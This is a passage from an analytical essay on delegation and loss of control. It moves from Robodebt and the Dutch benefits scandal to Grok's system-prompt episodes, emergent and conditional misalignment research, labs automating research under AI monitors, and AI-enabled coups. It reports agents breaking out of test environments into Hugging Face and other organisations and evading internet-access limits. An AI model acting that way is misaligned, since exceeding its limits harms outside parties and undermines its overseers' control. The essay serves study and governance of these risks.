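One way to decide between the readings is to look at what happened when the same people had both the knowledge and the authority to stop the scheme. If divided responsibility was the main problem, they should have stopped it. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 while it made improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, and restarted it after the Ombudsman's report, so the department knew how to stop it. By March 2019, the government's own solicitors had also clearly advised the department that averaging could not prove the debt in the case before the court. The department took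 another eight months to give up the method.

Divided responsibility therefore explains the scheme's approval in 2015 better than its survival after 2017. Even in 2015, the division was only partly a result of complexity. Withnell misled the other department, and Wilson later misled the Ombudsman. Both deceptions worked because one institution depended on another for information, but the division of responsibility did not make anyone lie. Many less senior officials may have known only their own part, and some who knew more objected. Colleen Taylor, who worked at Human Services, tried to raise concerns internally in 2017.

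### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error. As in Australia, officials could have intervened. One of the authority's legal advisers wrote in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice.

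The Dutch case differs in that judges could also have intervened, but for years they sided with the tax authority. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so Dutch officials could point to rulings in their favour, whereas Human Services had tried to avoid a ruling. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021. The second reading is stronger in the Dutch case because several institutions had looked at the rule and let it stand.

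### Who gained power and who lost control

As the operator, the Australian government gained power over current and former benefit recipients. It could demand money from 20,000 people a week without first proving that they owed it. Its managers also had an extreme form of what Feenberg calls operational autonomy, because they consulted no welfare organisations before imposing the scheme on people who could not opt out.

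Recipients lost control of their own cases because they could not see how the department had calculated a debt and often could not get the evidence to dispute it. Cabinet lost some control of its policy when it approved a proposal without knowing what was in it. The department lost control of accuracy and cost, though not of the system itself. The online part worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recouped A$785 million, nearly all of which it later had to refund.

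Accuracy fell through the mechanism in step 3, because the computer replaced the officers who had been most likely to notice a mistake. But officials had several other ways to discover the problem, and after they did, the deceptions and unfinished legal advice kept the scheme going.

The operators could have intervened at any time. One rule produced all the false debts, so they could have ended them all by changing it, as the shepherd's kind of control allows. The case is close to what the critical theorist expects, because the harm fell mainly on people with no say in the design, and officials who knew about it carried on. From the start, the scheme required proof from the people least able to provide it, and the promised savings depended on this. An instrumentalist could cite the two findings of corruption as evidence that dishonest people misused a neutral tool, but that does not explain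 why the scheme was designed this way.

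## Grok: an owner's attempts to steer a chatbot

Elon Musk's company xAI steers its chatbot, Grok, partly with instructions in plain English. It can be less sure of the result than the officials behind Robodebt, who had specified the calculation their computer would perform on a person's annual income. Twice in 2025, xAI had to explain replies that it said it had never wanted.

### One owner, a chatbot and a social network

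Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and later merged it into xAI. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He holds 85.1% of the voting power in SpaceX, as reported in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so the other shareholders cannot outvote him on how to run Grok or X.

In March 2026 X had about 550 million users and Grok had about 117 million a month, according to figures Social Media Today took from SpaceX's filing. Some reports include Grok's users in X's total. Anyone on X can tag Grok and get a public answer. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from the spring of 2025. Politics came up in 38% of them, and in 17.8% the user wanted Grok to check a claim. This makes Grok a kind of referee in political arguments, though a minor one so far, because its replies typically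 reached few people and 76.8% of the users tagged it only once.

People who distrust Grok can easily use another chatbot, and many already do. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have overshadowed Grok. Musk may gain more influence from a less visible use of the model. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), he has said that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace X's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the posts each user sees.

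### How persuasive chatbots are

The best evidence on how a steerable chatbot could affect people's opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models tested.

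The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Some debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them and still lost by 4.1 points.

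The models' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

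In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6p over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3p.

These effects faded. Among the people the researchers surveyed again, usually about ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. The researchers also paid people to sit through conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a reader on X can scroll past Grok's reply in a second. The results therefore apply more to Grok's private chats than to its public posts.

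Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns can all use the same AI, its developer has an advantage, because the developer decides which positions the model will argue for. Musk has that advantage with Grok, and he also owns the network where much of the arguing takes place.

### South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. The term refers to a widely rejected claim that the country's white minority faces extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

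xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with every user's question. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. The company attributed the change to an employee, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025), and said that the change had bypassed its usual review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

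The replies went on for a few hours before xAI reversed the change. IT-Online reported that xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. According to SpaceDaily, xAI also promised a stricter review process and a 24-hour monitoring team.

When a user asked Grok why it kept raising the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to. Chatbots can give plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour, so the reply is weak evidence by itself. However, xAI's statement confirmed that there had been an instruction. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". That gave people a reason to suspect him, but it does not show that he knew about the change.

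### "MechaHitler", July 2025

On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly and that users would notice a difference. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the same weekend, xAI added a line to the published system prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

xAI blamed a different change for what followed. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, it updated some of the code behind Grok's account on X, and the update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI said the update also made Grok draw on other users' posts even when they contained extremist views. Grok posted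 antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

The update was live for 16 hours. xAI deleted posts, said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, and froze the account on the evening of 8 July, although people could still use Grok privately. The company later removed the old instructions, reorganised the code and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", partly blaming users who had baited it.

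Knight Capital's failure also began with an update that revived something old. But an engineer could have worked out from Knight's code that the router would keep sending orders, whereas nobody could have predicted that a line about political correctness would lead Grok to praise Hitler. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of Grok's behavior came from the old instructions and how much from the new line in the published prompt.

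The remedies from May did not prevent any of this. Publishing the system prompt let journalists find the line about politically incorrect claims, but xAI said the harmful instructions had come in through other code. The monitoring team may not have existed yet, and stopping the posts took most of a day. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly.

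On 12 July, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing answers (he used a cruder phrase) and "mechahitler" (Maginative, 2025). He said he had spent several hours trying to fix this with the system prompt but had failed because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next version of the underlying model to be much better.

### Looking up the owner's opinion

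xAI released a new version, Grok 4, the day after it froze the account. The new model would sometimes search for Musk's opinion before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 sources it cited concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison got a similar result on his first attempt. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking which side it supported, in one word, and watching it search X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder reports that Grok also looked up Musk's views on abortion and the First Amendment, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

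Perhaps nobody at xAI asked for Grok to consult Musk's views. The system prompt did not tell it to, and the behaviour surprised some of the experts quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. A model that has learned that Musk owns its developer may treat his opinion as the closest thing it has to its own. A developer could also deliberately train a model to favour the developer's owner, and hide that it had done so. xAI soon said that Grok 4 had stopped searching for Musk's views. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version of the system prompt that tells Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values", but this does not help much if the model learned to defer to Musk during training.

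More recent evidence of a political slant is subtler. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which a simulated user first revealed their politics through small talk. On abortion, Grok 4.3 moved toward the views of conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas the older Grok 3 had moved toward the views of both groups. xAI may have intended the change, or it may be a side effect of another change in training. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually cannot tell which step in a system's development produced its behaviour.

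### Why a narrow instruction has wide effects

A chatbot receives its system prompt with every question, so an instruction about South Africa is present even when someone asks about baseball. In ordinary software, a programmer can write a condition that limits a rule to certain cases, but a prompt can only describe those cases, and the model may apply the instruction too broadly.

An instruction about tone can also describe a character. In the text that language models learn from, someone who boasts of offending the politically correct often expresses other opinions that go with the boast. A model told to write like that person may produce those opinions too. This would explain what happened in July, though xAI's account isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

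There is much better evidence that training can spill over in this way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about things unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

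The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) restates the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is fairer. A comparison model trained on secure code did not become misaligned.

Researchers at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening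 it in the misaligned models made them behave better. This supports the idea that narrow training can change which character a model plays. In the researchers' tests, training on only about 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of the insecure code.

Emergent misalignment does not happen in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. They could usually avoid it by stopping the training early, and the model kept most of what it had learned. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code made all four models in its tests less aligned, including models newer than GPT-4o. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rates of misaligned answers to unrelated questions were 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and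 27.3% after sports training. These studies use different questions and scoring, so their rates are not directly comparable.

A company that tests its own model can miss misalignment, because it may appear only in response to certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%. In another test, they trained a model on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

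All these experiments changed the model by training it on bad examples, whereas xAI blamed instructions for both of its episodes. In the closest result, which Schreiber and Goldstein cite, other researchers put bad medical or security advice in the prompt without any training and got misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time. Insecure code in the prompt had no such effect. Even the prompts that worked contained examples of harmful behaviour, not an instruction to be blunt.

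The experiments are more relevant to what Musk said he would do next. After failing to fix Grok with the prompt, he turned to the underlying model, which has to be changed through training. *A Code-Level Audit of X* also records that he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. True claims differ from bad advice, and training Grok on them may do no harm. But it could also have unexpected effects, since researchers did not expect a model trained on bad car maintenance advice to give advice about robbing banks.

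### Too much control or too little?

One reading of these events is that Musk has too much control. He can change what a chatbot tells over a hundred million people without the agreement of anyone outside his companies. In Feenberg's terms, this is operational autonomy on a very large scale. The South Africa replies promoted a claim close to one Musk had made, Grok 4 looked up his opinions, and a later version accommodated conservatives but not liberals on abortion. This reading doesn't depend on Musk having ordered any of it. By xAI's own account of the May incident, a single employee could change what Grok told the public about a political topic.

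The other reading is that Musk has too little control over Grok. It is hard to see what anyone would gain from a chatbot that brings up South African farmers in replies to baseball fans. The Hitler posts appeared just before xAI launched a new model, when the company had strong reason to avoid a scandal. Musk's complaint about the system prompt is the best evidence for this reading, because an owner who wanted to look competent would be unlikely to invent it. The complaint may have been a convenient excuse, since Musk was blaming the training data for something that xAI's own instructions had helped to cause. But the company would still have failed to foresee what its instructions would do.

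The evidence supports both readings because they are about different abilities. xAI had power because it could change all of Grok's replies at once, but it could not reliably predict what a change would do. In terms of the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, xAI could intervene but was poor at sensing what was wrong.

xAI's lack of control also gave the public some protection. People noticed the instruction about South Africa because Grok followed it clumsily. If Grok had raised the subject only with people who asked about South Africa, and in a reasonable tone, the replies might have continued for months. Timoneda needed thousands of conversations to show how Grok's treatment of liberals had changed. As xAI gets better at steering Grok, it should have fewer embarrassing failures, but outsiders will also find political steering harder to notice.

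xAI and Musk gained power over the people who use Grok and X, though neither episode shows that anyone changed their mind. xAI lost control of what Grok posted in its name, for a few hours in May and for most of a day in July. Each time, the mechanism was a short instruction with a much wider effect than xAI said it intended, and a review process that failed to catch it. Users had no say in the instructions, but they did much of the work of noticing that something was wrong.

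xAI could intervene, and did so both times. It could silence Grok on X more easily than Robodebt's officials could give up their expected savings, because little depended on Grok's replies. An instrumentalist would point to the poor review, and a critical theorist to the fact that nobody outside the company could object before a change took effect. Neither explains why Musk, who had complete authority over Grok and a strong motive to fix it, spent hours rewriting its instructions and still did not get the chatbot he wanted.

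## AI developers that delegate research to their own agents

xAI could not predict what a chatbot would do with a few lines of instructions. Two of its rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, are delegating something harder to check, which is the research that produces their next models. Their AI agents write code, run experiments and look for faults in other agents' work. During 2026, agents from both companies also got into computer systems that belonged to other organisations.

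### What the companies have handed over

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on delegating research to its own agents in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
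|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Lines added to the company's production code that it can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
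| Agents at work | About 30,000 at any one time in August 2026 | Agents doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform |
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 for each human workday in mid-August 2026 | Total running time of the agents in OpenAI's research organisation, in eight-hour days |
| "Automated research intern" | Reached by September 2026 | A system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

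None of these figures directly measures the speed of research. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's count of workdays has a similar problem, since an agent that runs all night on a useless experiment adds to the total. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the count measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

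"Leads" is also a generous word, because a person still sets the task. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no person involved), and Claude "leads" at AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but has not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that such measurements have no standard method and can involve AI systems rating AI work.

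The agents are best at tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

AI agents are worse at deciding what research to do than at carrying it out. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents'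 output. Fortune (2026) reports that the "automated AI researcher" OpenAI wants by March 2028 would set its own research questions.

### Has research sped up?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its conclusions in November 2026.

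METR found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

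Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower than METR's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports them as at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times in the later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, but he concedes that the public models alone would support the view that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

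In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. METR's findings weaken his argument but do not refute it, because they concern a different company. The findings are also limited because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive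 and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in protecting commercially sensitive details because it was about to sell shares to the public.

METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

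### Why the human checks come under pressure

In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But even if the staff were right, the company as a whole need not be anywhere near 12 times as fast. Anthropic explains the gap with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share $p$ of a process becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

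$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If agents make 55% of the research process 12 times faster, the whole process goes about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% would still take the same amount of time. At that point, the company can gain much more by speeding up the work people do than by improving the agents.

Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to its code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is useful because Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds. Because human review is slower, there is a temptation to replace it with the automated reviewer.

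Every action by Anthropic's agents passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system checks agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two records in a thousand, so people see roughly one record in every one to two million, compared with the one case in a hundred that officials reviewed in the invented benefits office.

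These numbers measure only what the monitors caught, not how much they missed, which matters most for control. It still makes sense for people to look at the worst cases instead of a random sample, since most agent decisions are presumably trivial.

People may also become worse at checking as they do less of the work. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." At OpenAI, one team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments because agents were answering the questions. These are anecdotes, but they fit Bainbridge's account of how people who rely on automation lose the skill they need when it fails.

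### What the companies gain

An AI developer that does research faster can sell better models sooner and spend the money on more computing power. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. By June, Anthropic's valuation was almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), and in November the company was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever. Customers pay for the models, not for how Anthropic develops them, so it is hard to tell how much of this growth comes from automated research.

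The clearest advantage for developers is private access to their newest models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released by the time of METR's report, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its researchers can use these models to build the next ones, while rivals and the public have only the older versions. Outsiders who judge Anthropic by its products will therefore tend to underestimate it.

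### Agents in other people's systems

In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

The first serious incident to become public followed in July. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, and between 11 and 13 July some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but a separate METR investigation, published in August, found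 that about 700 of some 1,200 had taken part.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. That averages about four a minute over three days, whereas Knight's router made well over a thousand trades a second. A few people watching the agents could probably have seen what was happening and stopped it, so speed explains much less of the loss of control here than it did at Knight.

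DeBardeleben objects to describing these agents as having gone rogue. OpenAI had told them to find and exploit weaknesses, made them less likely to refuse, and relied on barriers that failed. As far as he can tell, they were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. His reading is reasonable, and it makes the incident more like Wiener's bottle factory than a revolt. It is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI presumably also wanted the agents to stay inside the test, and they did not treat that as part of the goal.

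Anthropic had this problem too. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest test took place in April, more than three months before the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged another case of "misalignment" the day before it announced reaching that goal.

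The affected organisations had no part in the tests and no way to opt out. Hugging Face had to find and investigate the intrusion itself, before OpenAI knew about it.

### Who answers for what an agent does?

An employee who breaks into another company's systems can lose their job or go to prison, and usually knows this in advance. DeBardeleben argues that an AI agent has no career, reputation or liberty to lose, so the consequences of its actions fall on the people around it. Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off, but he regards this as repair, not a penalty the agent considered before acting.

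The law holds manufacturers and airlines responsible for an autopilot's failures, rather than the autopilot itself, and that works fairly well. DeBardeleben partly accepts this approach for AI agents, but he points out that a company's liability affects an agent only if the company turns it into limits on what the agent can do. Without such limits, liability applies only after the damage is done. He also considers giving AI systems something to lose, but warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

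He may put too much faith in human accountability. Some of the officials behind Robodebt seem to have concealed the problem because they had careers to protect. An agent without a career would not have that reason to bury legal advice. The officials faced no penalty for years, and only a few were eventually fined or demoted.

His practical proposal, which does not depend on that comparison, is that the process proposing an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. Anthropic's arrangements only partly meet this standard. Claude writes most of the code, an automated Claude reviewer checks it, and a Claude model judges whether coding sessions succeeded. Separate copies can catch each other's mistakes, but models with similar training may miss the same ones. People also review code, and METR provided an outside check, though Anthropic decided how much of it the public could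 read.

### What the pauses show

On 20 July, the day it discovered the break-in, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It later restored the service with more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused one type of training on the latest models it intended to release. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

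In early August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then its most capable model, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that when researchers can't use computing power as planned, they will find other uses for it. Restricting one model therefore does little to slow a whole company, though moving work away from the most dangerous model may still improve safety.

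Despite the stronger controls, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

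Some would say these pauses prove the developers were in control. The developers stopped valuable work and gave up a product launch, and the agents did not resist. An operator that had lost control in the stricter sense, with no clear path to regaining it, could not have done any of this. The developers also gave up too much for the pauses to be merely symbolic.

But a company pauses training because something unintended has happened. In July OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but for a week it did not know that it needed to. It was like Wiener's patient, who had sound muscles but could not sense where his limbs were. The incident arguably met the European Union's looser definition of loss of control, since OpenAI could shut its models down but could not reliably direct them. OpenAI did better in September, when it traced the problem to one training run and stopped that run.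 It was also able to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had not managed to make the model stay within its limits.

The pauses do not seem to have slowed the industry much. Anthropic completed one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, around the time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures on how well the company's models predict text, a measure OpenAI hopes developers can use to agree on a pace. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures cover GPT-6.2 and a further internal model. OpenAI therefore has models beyond the one it shelved, though the figures do not show whether it trained them before or after the September pause.

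Anthropic had predicted part of this in June, when it wrote that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. It also said it would probably slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same. This position is close to the determinist's view, except that Anthropic thinks an agreement could change the outcome. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI.

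### Who gained power and who lost control

The operators, OpenAI and Anthropic, gained power mainly over their competitors. They also gained some over governments and the public, who depend on them for information about how fast the technology is advancing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a government may have the formal authority to regulate AI research while the developers keep much of the real authority because they have the data.

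OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for several days in July. Hugging Face lost control of part of its systems, although it had delegated nothing to those agents. The companies had replaced human approval with barriers and automated monitoring, which were supposed to meet the "unless" condition in step 4. The barriers failed, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice.

The developers intervened as soon as they knew. This favours Wiener's view over that of the critical theorist, who would expect them to carry on while outsiders bore the harm. But the instrumentalist also has a good case, because better barriers and a person on watch might have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI chose to run such tests with so little supervision.

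Neither company yet depends on its agents too heavily to stop them, but that may change if the agents also do the safety work. OpenAI hopes its automated researcher will also do safety research. In one week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 12% of its computing power for AI-driven research to safety, twice the share safety received in its AI research as a whole. If agents did most of the safety work, a company that switched them all off after an incident would also lose much of its ability to find out what had gone wrong.

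## Two catastrophic scenarios: a few seize power, or everyone loses control

In July 2026 OpenAI could still shut down its agents, and governments could still regulate OpenAI. AI governance researchers worry about futures in which one or the other is no longer possible. A small group might use AI systems to take over one or more countries and could become impossible to remove. Or people in general might lose the ability to direct the systems that their societies run on, leaving nobody in charge. These scenarios are extreme versions of the gain in power and the loss of control in the argument about delegation. Neither has happened, so the evidence is mostly history, theory and expert opinion.

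### Seizure: rulers who need nobody

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They had formal command of the army, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers of the elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, a refugee from Nazi Germany, thought that every ruler has this weakness. In *On Violence* (1970) she argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers who are willing to obey. She thought robot soldiers could change this, because they would remove the human factor and might let one person with a push button destroy anyone they pleased. (Arendt used "power" for people's ability to act together, so in her vocabulary the person with the button has violence without power. In the sense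 used here, that person has a great deal of power.)

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar turned this fear into a detailed argument in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs many people to fight, administer and work for them.
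2. Those people can refuse, and sometimes enough of them do.
3. AI systems will become able to do their jobs.
4. A small group will be able to make those systems obey it and nobody else.
5. Some group in that position will try to seize power, and nobody will be able to stop it in time.

Premise 1 is true of almost any large undertaking. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. But a coup may need fewer active supporters than these numbers suggest. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, because they persuaded the rest of the army to stay in its barracks.

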